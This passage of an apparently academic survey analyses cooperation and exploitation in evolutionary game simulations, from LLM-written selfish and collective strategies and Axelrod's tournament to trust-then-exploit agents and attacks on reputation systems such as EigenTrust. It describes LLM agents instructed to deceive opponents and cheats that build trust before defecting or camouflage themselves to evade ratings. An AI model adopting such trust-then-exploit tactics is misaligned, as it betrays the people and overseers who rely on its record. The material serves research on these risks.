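In the last experiment, 512 simulated users each begin with a model and a disposition. Their agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and disposition, but not the particular program, which users are assumed not to see. The imitation rule is the same as in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, but payoffs here range only from 0 to 1, so at the standard setting the chance of copying never exceeds 73 per cent.

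The following results come from runs in which each agent played 16 games per generation. Runs with four games gave nearly the same picture.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective agents, groups of 4 | 40% | 19% | 54% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| Collective agents, groups of 64 | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 14% |

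In large groups, selfish agents win in all three games and welfare collapses. In the collective-risk dilemma it falls to 23 per cent, slightly lower than if every agent defected, because the few remaining contributors contribute without reaching the threshold.

The two GPT strategies described above help explain the effect of group size. Suppose half the population follows each rule and groups of four form at random. A collective agent earns 35.8 points on average and a selfish one 30.4. Selfish agents do better within any one group, but a collective agent is often the second one its group needs to sustain cooperation, because exactly one of its three partners is collective 37.5 per cent of the time. In a group of 64 it would have to be the thirty-second, which happens only 10 per cent of the time, and selfish agents earn slightly more, 30.6 points to 30.3. Small groups also vary more in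 composition. If collective agents make up 40 per cent of the population, about half of all groups of four contain enough of them to sustain cooperation, compared with about 7 per cent of groups of 64.

In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also weakens as the group grows. The multiplier stays at 2, so a contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Keeping the private return at half would require a multiplier of 32. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of group size from that of the weaker incentive.

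There is less evidence on how the benefit of cooperation alone affects the results. More collective agents remained in the common-pool game, where the difference between a collective and a selfish group is largest, than in the other games. In an earlier version of the paper, Willis and colleagues raised the public goods multiplier from 2 to 3 and found very similar results, but only for fixed mixtures, not the copying experiment. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had older models choose afresh each round in groups of three, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. They report that cooperation across their games was sensitive to incentives and declined near the end.

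*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a difficulty in telling whether payoffs drive the spread of selfish agents. In earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes, successful agents advised their successors, who wrote new strategies. Cooperation might change there even without selection, because models tend to rewrite strategies in a certain direction. Willis and colleagues avoid most of this problem by drawing every strategy from a fixed collection. They also varied how strongly payoffs influence copying. In public goods groups of four, collective agents ended at 53 per cent when the influence was weak and 18 per cent when it was strong. In groups of 64, the figures were 23 and 4 per cent. This is what one would expect if selfish agents spread because they earn more.

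### Newer models and older ones

The earlier version of the paper compared six models, including the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, it found that newer models made collective outcomes worse, which seems to conflict with the cooperative tendency that persisted in the prisoner's dilemma. The revised version tests only three recent models and no longer compares newer models with older ones. The original six also differed in size, developer and reasoning ability, so comparing them could hardly have settled whether newer models make outcomes worse.

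The two findings may also be compatible. Both lines of work tested GPT-5.4 Mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, its aggressive agents earned just over 1 point a round and took over in 2 per cent of the runs that began with equal shares and used the direct request. In public goods groups of 64, its selfish agents ended up as 66 per cent of the population. The instructions differed, but so did the other players' ability to punish a defector, and that difference alone could reverse the result.

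Rankings of models are less stable than the success of selfish agents in large groups. In the earlier version, which called selfish agents "exploitative", those from Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common at the end of all 100 public goods runs, for both group sizes. In the revised version, selfish agents from the same model ended at 6 per cent in groups of 64. The wording, the competing models and the copying rule all changed between versions.

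### Is a selfish agent a payoff-maximiser?

The aggressive agents in the 2025 study clearly were not maximising their own payoff. In one condition, Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o criticise and rewrite its strategies. The aggressive strategies then earned 2.20 points against aggressive opponents, 2.57 against cooperative ones and 2.63 against neutral ones. Cooperative strategies earned 2.53, 2.99 and 2.99 against the same three types, so a player who cared only about payoff would choose to cooperate whatever the opponent. The aggressive agents did score slightly more than their opponents, but they lowered their own payoff to do so. Rewriting had improved their strategies mainly by making them more cooperative.

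"Selfish" is closer to a goal than "aggressive" is, but the prompt specifies a selfish mindset without telling the model to maximise its payoff. The resulting agents sometimes cooperate. In the copying experiment with public goods groups of four, 63 per cent of moves were cooperative although only 40 per cent of agents were collective. Even if the collective agents always cooperated, the selfish ones must have cooperated at least 38 per cent of the time. In common-pool groups of four under strong selection, selfish agents written by Gemini made up 87 per cent of the population, but welfare was still 94 per cent.

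However, these agents don't find the best reply to their partners either. When GPT's typical selfish strategy plays the public goods game with three of its typical collective ones, it starts cooperating in round three and earns 41.5 points. An agent that always defected would earn 50, because the three collective agents would have kept cooperating without it. The selfish strategy behaves like a suspicious reciprocator, which waits for others to cooperate first and defects at the end.

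Constant defection isn't always the best selfish strategy, however. If exactly one contributor is missing in the collective-risk dilemma, an agent earns 2 by contributing and 1 by defecting. In the common-pool game, an agent with three partners who always hold back earns 46.1 points by taking the larger harvest throughout. It earns 46.9 if it holds back for the first eight rounds, and each partner then gets 31.5 instead of 23.1. In such cases, a simulation that modeled self-interested agents as constant defectors would overstate the harm they cause. The approximation is much better in a public goods game with 64 players, because an agent gets back almost nothing from its own contribution and can rarely change the whole group's behavior.

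### What a fixed program leaves out

A program written in advance can respond to a game's history only in ways its author foresaw. The selfish strategy that earned 41.5 instead of 50 never tests whether its partners would tolerate further defection. An LLM choosing each move might find out, but it might also misread the history, which the method was designed to avoid. Fixed programs also exclude promises, threats and appeals, so the seeds that argued for cooperation in the Red-Black Game could not have influenced other players by argument here.

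In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that can read the opponent's code during play. The programs play ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, the agents see what the opponent submitted and may rewrite their own program. One type of agent is told to maximise its payoff. A second has the same goal but must avoid deception and exploitation, and a third may deceive whenever it helps.

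The agents often revised their programs in response to their opponents. After the first match, the judge model classed only 9.9 per cent of programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, while direct inspection of the opponent's code became less common after the first match. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, but did not score substantially higher than their opponents.

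Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs between types to calculate which would spread under the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. Plain payoff-maximisers won everywhere in this game. The instruction to maximise payoff thus produced the most successful type in the Coin Game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Both games have only two players, and the study used a single model. The calculation also holds the payoffs between types fixed, so the agents do not rewrite their programs as the population changes.

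## Agents that cooperate until trusted and then defect

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but gained little by it. The human entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had a similar experience. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes how 62 entrants who had seen the first tournament's results tried to apply its lessons. Some concluded that they should be forgiving, and others that they could gain by exploiting forgiving opponents.

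Every program played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each move had a 0.35 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the final move. When two programs always cooperated with each other, each earned 453 points, the equivalent of 3 points a move for 151 moves.

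### Exploiters in Axelrod's tournament

Tranquilizer, by Craig Feathers, cooperates for the first one or two dozen moves if its partner does too. Then it defects once without provocation, and if the partner doesn't retaliate, it defects more often. As long as it averages at least 2.25 points a move, it never defects twice in a row or on more than a quarter of its moves. This works well against tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two consecutive defections. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but in the second it finished 24th. It earned 56 points less against Tranquilizer than tit-for-tat did, and it lost even more to a program that opened with a defection. Tranquilizer itself finished only 27th, with 405.9 points against tit-for-tat's winning 434.7, because too many of its other opponents retaliated.

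Paul Harrington's program, which Axelrod calls Harrington, did better, coming eighth with 425.5 points. It was the only one of the top fifteen that would ever defect first. It plays a variant of tit-for-tat that always defects on move 37 and then defects at random with increasing probability. It stops the random defections if its partner retaliates at once.

Axelrod then simulated a long series of further tournaments. In each generation, a program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score, and no new programs could enter. The eleven lowest-ranked programs lost half their share within five generations, and by the fiftieth the bottom third had almost disappeared. Harrington grew for about 200 generations, alongside tit-for-tat. By then the programs it could exploit were dying out, and it began to lose ground to programs that did well with one another. By generation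 1,000 it was extinct, while tit-for-tat was still growing faster than any other program.

So Harrington's eighth place depended on the presence of programs it could exploit, and its success did nothing to preserve them. With a different mixture of programs, an exploiter could even have come first. Axelrod recalculated the scores six times, each time making a different kind of opponent five times as common. Tit-for-tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments. A program by Robert Leyland, which had come 49th in the real tournament, won the sixth. It also cooperates at first and then tests how much it can get away with. The opponent that was made more common in this version builds a statistical model of its partner, and the early cooperation of Leyland's program misled it badly enough to earn the program 90 points more than tit-for-tat.

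The Fortran code for all 63 programs survives. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) connects it to a modern software library without rewriting it, so researchers can now put the original exploiters in new mixed populations.

### A partner that stops checking

Axelrod's programs had automatic access to every move their partners made. In practice, finding out whether a partner cooperated can take effort, as when a customer checks whether an online shop's recommendation was honest. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a way to save this effort and includes an agent that exploits that trust.

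They use the donation game with a cost of 1 point and a benefit of 2, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. A match lasts 50 rounds on average, and finding out what the partner did costs 0.25 points a round. The population of 100 agents draws on five rules. Unconditional cooperators and constant defectors never check, and tit-for-tat players check every round. The other two rules depend on trust:

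- TUC, short for trust-based cooperation, starts as tit-for-tat. Its trust in a partner is the number of times the partner has cooperated minus the number of times it has defected. When this reaches 3, TUC cooperates every round and checks with a probability of only 0.25. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.
- TUD, or trust-based defection, also starts as tit-for-tat, but defects in every round once its trust reaches 3.

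TUD is a trust-then-exploit agent designed to play against TUC. Both have the same threshold, so TUD starts defecting in the same round that TUC stops checking regularly. After three rounds of mutual cooperation, TUD exploits TUC for four rounds on average before a check exposes it. Both then defect for the remaining 43 rounds. With the values above, the player on the left earns these average totals in a 50-round match.

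| | against unconditional cooperator | against TUC | against TUD | against constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 50 | 50 | −44 | −50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37.5 | 37.5 | −10.5 | −13.5 |
| TUC | 46.3 | 46.3 | −12.5 | −13.5 |
| TUD | 96.3 | 10.3 | 2.3 | −13.5 |
| Constant defector | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At this checking rate, TUD does poorly against TUC. A lone TUD in a population of TUCs earns 10.3 points, whereas it would have earned 46.3 by behaving like them. Defecting would earn it more only if the TUCs checked less than about once in 29 rounds. TUD mainly exploits unconditional cooperators. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn 3.7 points more than TUCs because they never lose points by checking. They can therefore gradually replace the TUCs and leave the population open to both kinds of defector.

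Agents imitate one another by the same formula as in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, but payoffs have much less influence. An agent has only a 52.5 per cent chance of copying one that earns a whole point more per round. Agents also sometimes switch to a random strategy, but Han and colleagues assume this is so rare that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population therefore never contains more than two strategies at once, and the "frequency" of a strategy is the proportion of time for which the whole population follows it. We can use the model to find which strategies tend to replace which, but not how all five would fare in the same population.

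TUC is the most common strategy when checking costs between 0 and about 0.3 points. At zero cost, the population spends most of its time playing either TUC or tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat declines steeply as the cost rises. Judging by the table, this is probably because unconditional cooperators out-earn tit-for-tat players by 12.5 points a match at a cost of 0.25, and so replace them much faster than they replace TUCs. When the cost of checking is high, constant defectors prevail. TUC and TUD still increase cooperation at these costs, partly because TUDs, unlike constant defectors, cooperate for a few rounds.

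The outcome also depends on how often TUC checks. If it checks very rarely, tit-for-tat prevails when the checking cost is low, TUD when it is intermediate and constant defectors when it is high. TUC does best at an intermediate checking rate, which avoids most of the cost but still catches an exploiter fairly soon. When the checking cost is low and TUCs very rarely check, adding the two trust-based types reduces cooperation, because TUCs let TUD spread in a population that tit-for-tat would have protected.

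Han and colleagues also multiplied the game's payoffs by a factor γ while keeping the payoff deducted for each check unchanged. In matches of 20 rounds, constant defectors were the most common type when γ was 0.1, TUC at medium values, and TUD by a wide margin when γ was 1,000. In longer matches, TUC remained the most common type even when γ was high. Han and colleagues argue that when γ is high, a TUD gains so much from its first betrayals that reciprocators can't catch up in a short match.

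The temptation to betray can't fully explain TUD's success at high stakes, and the way agents copy one another may matter as much. In a 20-round match with free checks, a lone TUD among TUCs earns about 11 times γ, less than the 20 times γ that TUCs earn from one another. But raising γ also magnifies the payoff differences that drive imitation, so when γ is 1,000, agents almost always copy whoever earns more. In a population of TUDs, each of the other four types earns less than the TUDs when it first appears, so it can spread only if agents happen to copy a lower earner, which they rarely do at that γ.

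The main results also hold when trust takes 5 or 10 rounds to establish. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model favours TUD because TUD knows exactly when its partner starts to trust it. The model also assumes that agents never make mistakes. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) adds errors to the same strategies and finds that TUC can be more robust to them than tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating. A TUC that isn't checking, and so could be exploited by TUD, will probably miss an honest partner's mistake and keep cooperating.

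### Defecting only in the last round

None of these five rules depends on the round number. Suppose an agent in the earlier ten-round prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds but always defects in the tenth. The player on the left then earns the following totals.

| | against reciprocator | against last-round defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 30 | 27 |
| Last-round defector | 32 | 28 |

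A last-round defector earns at least as much as a reciprocator would against any partner. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population and the rest are last-round defectors, the last-round defectors average 28 + 4x and the reciprocators 27 + 3x. The last-round defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + x at any share, but constant defectors earn more than reciprocators only if reciprocators are rare enough. Against an unconditional cooperator, a last-round defector earns 32 and a reciprocator earns 30. Both earn 9 against a constant defector.

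If shares change between generations by the rule used in the earlier threshold calculation, last-round defectors take about 190 generations to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. The damage is small at first, with 90 per cent of moves still cooperative after they take over and the average payoff down only from 30 to 28. Last-round defectors also resist constant defectors almost as well as reciprocators do. They earn more than constant defectors once they exceed a fifteenth of the population, compared with a seventeenth for reciprocators.

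The ninth round is now effectively the last one in which a partner's behaviour depends on what happened before. An agent that defects in the last two rounds earns 30 against a last-round defector, while last-round defectors earn 28 against each other. The newcomer therefore again has an advantage, whatever its share of the population. The same reasoning then applies to the eighth round. Each step lowers the average payoff by another 2 points and weakens the population's defence against constant defectors. Agents that cooperate only in the first three rounds earn more than constant defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population, and those that cooperate only in the first two cannot earn more at any share.

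In the simulations in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found that exploitation eventually eliminates cooperation, but partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first. These simulations preserve the equilibrium structure of the full finite game. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to the restricted set of strategies, which left the game with many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection.

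### Unknown endings and occasional checks

When agents don't know which round is the last, they can't defect in any round without risking retaliation. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, and an agent defects once against a tit-for-tat player. It gains 2 points immediately. If there is a next round, the partner retaliates while the agent cooperates to make amends, and the agent loses 3 points. The expected loss is therefore 2.7 points, which is more than the gain. A single defection raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of another round is below two thirds.

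*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. The number is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The argument for defecting, which reasons backward from the last round, depends on every one of these levels of knowledge.

Occasional checking instead encourages earlier betrayal. Against a tit-for-tat player in the ten-round game, an agent does best by defecting only in round ten, which earns it 32 points. Defecting from round nine would earn it 30. However, a TUC that already trusts the agent has a three in four chance of missing the first defection. Against a TUC, an agent that keeps defecting until the end does best to start in round eight and can expect 33.25 points. An agent can expect slightly more, about 33.7,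 by starting in round seven, as long as it answers any retaliation in round eight by cooperating in round nine and defecting again in round ten.

Even when the number of rounds is unknown, a partner that checks only a quarter of the time is not fully protected from exploitation. Counting from the round in which trust is established, with a 90 per cent chance of each further round, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points on average, and one that defects permanently, as TUD does, earns 22.3. An agent that defects until its partner retaliates and then cooperates for good earns 32.9, because TUC reverts to tit-for-tat when it discovers a defection, and tit-for-tat cooperates again after one cooperative move. Han and colleagues' model contains no exploiter that resumes cooperating after retaliation, so it may understate how vulnerable TUC is, although such an agent would gain less if it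 lost points by checking for retaliation.

### Imitating a reciprocator

The backward reasoning in the ten-round game suggests that two payoff-maximisers who understand it should defect from the start, but people in experiments usually don't. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that selfish players can have good reason to cooperate if one of them might be a different type of player.

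Kreps and colleagues model two players, Row and Column, who both know how many rounds they will play. Row maximises its payoff, but Column believes there is a small chance, *q*, that Row can only play tit-for-tat. The payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. A lone defector gets *a*, and the other player gets *b*, which is negative. On this scale, the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5.

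If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, it becomes common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. Both players then defect until the end and earn nothing more. As long as Row has made no such move, Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Over n remaining rounds, this earns Column n if Row is a tit-for-tat player. If Row is not, Column receives the sucker's payoff, b, at most once. Column can therefore expect at least qn + b, where q is the probability it assigns to Row being a tit-for-tat player.

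Row can share in this gain by continuing to play tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player's total never falls more than a − b behind its partner's. After allowing for the worst that Column might do in the meantime, Kreps and colleagues show that Row can expect at least q(n − 2) + 4b − a if it keeps up the imitation when tit-for-tat would cooperate. If it defects instead, it gets at most a now and nothing afterwards. Imitation is therefore certainly better whenever

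n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 2 + 6/q. If Column puts the probability q that Row is a reciprocator at 10 per cent, Row imitates one for certain as long as more than 62 rounds remain. At 1 per cent, the threshold is 602 rounds. In a 1,000-round game with q at 10 per cent, Row behaves exactly like a reciprocator for at least the first 938 rounds. Kreps and colleagues also derive a limit on the total number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so defection takes up a smaller share of the rounds as games get longer.

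Kreps and colleagues point out that the formula's bound isn't tight. For a ten-round game, it guarantees imitation in the first round only if q exceeds three quarters, but the players might well cooperate at much lower values of q.

The possibility that Row plays tit-for-tat produces cooperation in every equilibrium of a long enough game. A small chance that Row always cooperates would not lead to cooperation, because Column would lose nothing by defecting against such a partner. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who might enjoy mutual cooperation so much that they would not want to exploit a cooperating partner. If each player thinks the other might be like this, cooperation lasts until the last few rounds in one equilibrium but not in others. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout.

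Reciprocators can change how other agents behave even when none are present, as long as their absence is not common knowledge. In one variation, Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row is not sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat until near the end in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because it benefits as well.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it appears to predict behaviour well.

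The result also depends on whether the population's composition can change. If the experimenter keeps reciprocators at 10 per cent, payoff-maximisers have a lasting reason to imitate them. In an evolving population, reciprocators become rarer because imitators that defect near the end out-earn them. If players adjust their beliefs to the new shares, q falls and the final phase in which defection may occur grows longer. At 5 per cent, the bound on its length is 122 rounds.

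### When two types behave as one

In a game with a known end, a payoff-maximiser and a trust-then-exploit agent can make the same moves. The payoff-maximiser's last-round defection meets both conditions in *Fig*'s definition of betrayal, because it breaks an established pattern of cooperation and brings an advantage. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical selfish strategy for the public goods game always defects in the last round, although it was not instructed to win anyone's trust first.

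If a simulation makes a quarter of its agents "self-interested" and another quarter "deceptive", the two types may behave identically. Replacing the deceptive agents with self-interested ones would then change nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that deception is harmless.

TUD defects when its trust reaches the threshold, even if it would earn more by continuing to cooperate, whereas a payoff-maximiser defects when the immediate gain exceeds what it expects to lose later. If the experimenter extends the game from ten rounds to fifty, TUD still betrays a cooperative partner in round four, but a payoff-maximiser facing tit-for-tat defects in round fifty instead of round ten. If the players don't know when the game will end and another round is likely enough, the payoff-maximiser never defects against tit-for-tat, while TUD behaves as before.

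The label matters less to a partner deciding whom to trust, who cannot tell a reciprocator from either of the other two after nine rounds of cooperation in a ten-round game. The same problem arises when many partners pool their experience in a public score. An agent can cooperate long enough to earn a high trust value and then cheat, which *Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) calls a "lag attack". Agents that can talk have other ways to win trust before they defect.

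## Reputation systems tested against camouflaged cheats

A public score lets an agent judge a stranger by other agents' experience. But it also lets a cheat with a good score deceive anyone who relies on that score, not just the partners it has treated well. Designers of reputation systems have therefore tested their scores against cheats that behave honestly part of the time.

One early test concerns file-sharing networks, in which users downloaded files directly from one another's computers, called peers. Anyone could join anonymously, and some peers answered almost any request with a fake or damaged file. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a score that steers users away from such peers and simulated it against increasingly devious cheats. The mix of peers and each peer's behaviour are fixed for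 the whole run, so a low score can isolate a cheat but can't make it honest.

### How ratings become a global score

After each download, a peer rates the source +1 for a good file and −1 for a bad one. Peer i's balance for peer j, written sᵢⱼ, is the sum of these ratings. Peer i counts negative balances as zero and divides each balance by the total of its positive ones:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0).

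Each peer thus has one unit of trust to hand out, and a cheat gains nothing by giving its friends enormous ratings. But a peer with a bad record looks the same as a stranger, because both get zero.

The next step gives more weight to the opinions of trusted peers. All peers start with provisional scores that add up to 1. Each peer divides its score among the peers it has rated, in proportion to its c values, and the total a peer receives becomes its new score. The new list of scores is Cᵀt, where t is the old list and C is the table of c values. The first multiplication uses the opinions of a peer's acquaintances, the second uses those of their acquaintances, and so on. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores barely changed after ten multiplications.

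This simple version is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose a network has two honest peers, P and A, and two cheats that rate only each other. P trusts only A. A has a balance of nine with P and one with the first cheat, which once served it a good file, so A gives 90 per cent of its trust to P and 10 per cent to the cheat. In every round a tenth of A's score goes to the cheats and never returns, so they eventually hold all the trust in the network.

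EigenTrust prevents this by returning a fixed share of all trust, a, to a few pre-trusted peers in every round. These might be the network's designers or its first users. The new scores are then

(1 − a)Cᵀt + ap,

where p divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted peers. If P is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.47 for P, 0.38 for A and 0.15 for the two cheats together. If A had never received a good file from a cheat, the cheats would have ended with nothing. The protection fails if a pre-trusted peer belongs to the colluding group, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few.

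When several peers offer a file, a user picks one with probability proportional to its score. One choice in ten goes to a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers have a chance to build a score.

### Cheats that work alone, together or in disguise

The basic network has 60 ordinary honest peers and three pre-trusted ones. Honest peers serve a bad file 5 per cent of the time by mistake. The cheats are powerful because they connect to the ten best-connected peers and answer a large share of the requests that reach them.

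In the first attack, lone cheats served only bad files and gave good ratings to any other cheats they met. Kamvar and colleagues raised the cheats' share of the network from 0 to 70 per cent in steps of ten points. With EigenTrust, about 10 per cent of downloads were bad, largely because of honest peers' mistakes.

In the second attack, the cheats know each other from the start and form a chain in which each gives all its trust to the next. When cheats made up 40 per cent of the network, about 87 per cent of downloads were bad if users chose sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust. Colluding gained the cheats almost nothing because of the pre-trusted peers. Without those peers, it raised the cheats' scores considerably.

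Colluding cheats did much more damage when they camouflaged themselves by serving some good files. Kamvar and colleagues varied the share of good files from 0 to 90 per cent, and bad downloads peaked at 28 per cent, when half of the cheats' files were good. Only 20 of the 73 peers (27 per cent) were cheats, a smaller share than in the test of undisguised colluders, but they did nearly three times as much damage.

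The way peers calculate their balances helps explain why the peak comes at one half. A negative balance counts as no trust, so a cheat whose files are mostly bad loses the trust of each partner, while one whose files are mostly good keeps it but delivers fewer bad files. Camouflage also works against cheats that want to keep good files out of circulation. At 30 per cent good files, they delivered 1,850 good files along with 5,000 bad ones. Once good files exceeded 20 per cent, further increases added more good uploads than bad downloads.

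In the fourth attack, spies serve only good files and give all the trust they earn to colluders that serve only bad ones. Honest peers have no reason to give a spy a bad rating, so it can support the colluders indefinitely. Kamvar and colleagues calculate that 500 good uploads lead to about 5,000 bad downloads this way, compared with about 2,500 for camouflage, and conclude that cheats would probably prefer to use spies.

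However, the experiment with spies had 40 malicious peers out of 103, twice as many as the one with camouflage. The paper also reports that 40 colluders without any spies caused almost as many bad downloads as teams that included spies. These colluders used the second attack again, which had produced only about 10 per cent bad downloads at nearly the same share of cheats. The extra damage may therefore come from the number of cheats rather than from the division of labour.

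In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, a 2007 follow-up that uses the same simulator, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues nevertheless regard spies as a serious weakness of EigenTrust. Their method relies on spies and colluders giving good ratings only to malicious peers. If trust flows backwards, from the peer that received a rating to the peer that gave it, trust from the pre-trusted peers never reaches the cheats. The cheats can respond by rating some honest peers well, and Donato and colleagues add this to the list of attacks. They report that a combination of measures reduces bad downloads in the cases that EigenTrust alone can't handle.

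### Where EigenTrust fails

Some attacks target the calculation of the scores. A peer that calculated its own score could lie, so EigenTrust has several other peers calculate it and settles disagreements by majority vote. A colluding group that makes up more than 40 per cent of the network can influence these votes. The results for larger shares of lone cheats assume that the scores are calculated correctly, so they show how well the scores identify cheats but not whether the whole system would still work with so many of them.

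In a Sybil attack, a single adversary creates thousands of identities and replaces each one after it serves one bad file. Users choose a peer with a score of zero one time in ten, and the adversary now controls most of these peers. Users hardly ever select honest newcomers because they are so outnumbered. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that a computer can't.

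EigenTrust also doesn't protect against a peer that serves one infected file in every hundred. The peer still scores +98 for those hundred downloads, because EigenTrust subtracts only one point for a virus, the same as for a mislabelled song.

### How many cheats a good record covers

A cheat can also behave honestly for a while and then stop. To see how long its record protects it, take the Beta reputation score, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, use as a standard for comparison. It estimates from a seller's whole history how likely the next deal is to be good:

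(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A newcomer's score starts at 0.5. After 20 honest deals, a seller's score is 21/22, or about 0.95. If buyers avoid anyone below 0.70, the seller can then cheat eight times, which lowers its score to exactly 21/30, and a ninth cheat takes it below the limit. After 200 honest deals, it could cheat 85 times without falling below the limit.

One remedy is to give old deals less weight. If each new deal multiplies the weight of all earlier deals by 0.8, 20 honest deals have a combined weight of 4.94, and the seller's reputation score falls below 0.70 after the second cheat.

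| Cheats after 20 honest deals | Score from the full record | Score with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Forgetting also limits a patient cheat that never lets its score fall below 0.70. It can cheat only in every eleventh deal, or 9 per cent, whereas with the full record it can eventually cheat in about 30 per cent of its deals.

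This protection disadvantages honest sellers. With forgetting, even a perfect record never scores above 6/7, or 0.857, so buyers can't tell a seller with 2,000 honest deals from one with 20. The effect on honest sellers that make mistakes is more serious. One that fails in 5 per cent of its deals, like the honest peers in the EigenTrust simulations, settles at about 0.95 on the full record. With forgetting, a second mistake within ten deals of the first, which happens about 40 per cent of the time, takes its score below 0.70. Three honest deals might then be enough to recover, but buyers who avoid everyone below 0.70 won't give the seller the chance. EigenTrust's practice of sending one choice in ten to peers without a score would help.

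Even when the reputation system gives less weight to older deals, it fails to stop a cheat that only rarely sends an infected file. One bad deal after a long clean record lowers the cheat's score to 0.71, and the score recovers fully long before the cheat sends the next infected file.

### Cheating before the news arrives

These calculations assume that buyers learn of every cheat immediately. But news takes time to spread, and the reputation-lag attack exploits the delay before victims' complaints reach anyone else. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) simulates a single attacker facing 400 users connected by about 3,900 links. Each linked pair exchanges everything it knows about the attacker once per unit of time on average. A user refuses to deal with the attacker once it knows of at least five more cheats than honest deals.

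An attacker that did nothing but cheat would succeed five times if news travelled instantly, but could cheat each of the 400 users five times, or 2,000 times in total, if news didn't travel at all. Between these extremes, the number of successful cheats depends mainly on the attacker's speed. It reaches the midpoint when the attacker acts about as often as all the users together exchange news.

Honest deals help the attacker much more if it completes them before it starts cheating. When it scattered 64 honest deals at random among its cheats, it gained about 64 extra cheats. If it completes them first and waits until everyone has heard about them, each of the 400 users will tolerate 69 cheats instead of five. The maximum is then 27,600 cheats, so each honest deal allows 400 extra cheats instead of one. Very fast attackers came close to this maximum if they waited about one unit of time, slightly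 longer than news took on average to reach everybody. Rapid communication therefore also helps the attacker at first, by spreading its good reputation.

Cheating users with few connections gave only a small advantage, which disappeared when all users had similar positions in the network.

The largest figures require an attacker to act tens of thousands of times while the users exchange a few messages each. Sirur and Muller concede that this may be unrealistic where communication is fast, but consider it possible where news takes days or weeks to arrive. They suggest shortening the delay or limiting how many transactions an agent can make, but tested neither. Forgetting old deals would not protect users from the burst itself, because a complaint that hasn't arrived can't lower the attacker's score. One attacker among 400 honest users is enough if it acts fast enough, whereas in EigenTrust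 the damage depended on the proportion of cheats and their degree of camouflage.

### Language-model sellers under ratings and warrants

In these simulations, the programmers wrote the attacks. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would find such weaknesses themselves. Its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, lasts ten rounds and has ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by the older model GPT-4o. The sellers have no assigned types, and their only assigned goal is to maximise profit.

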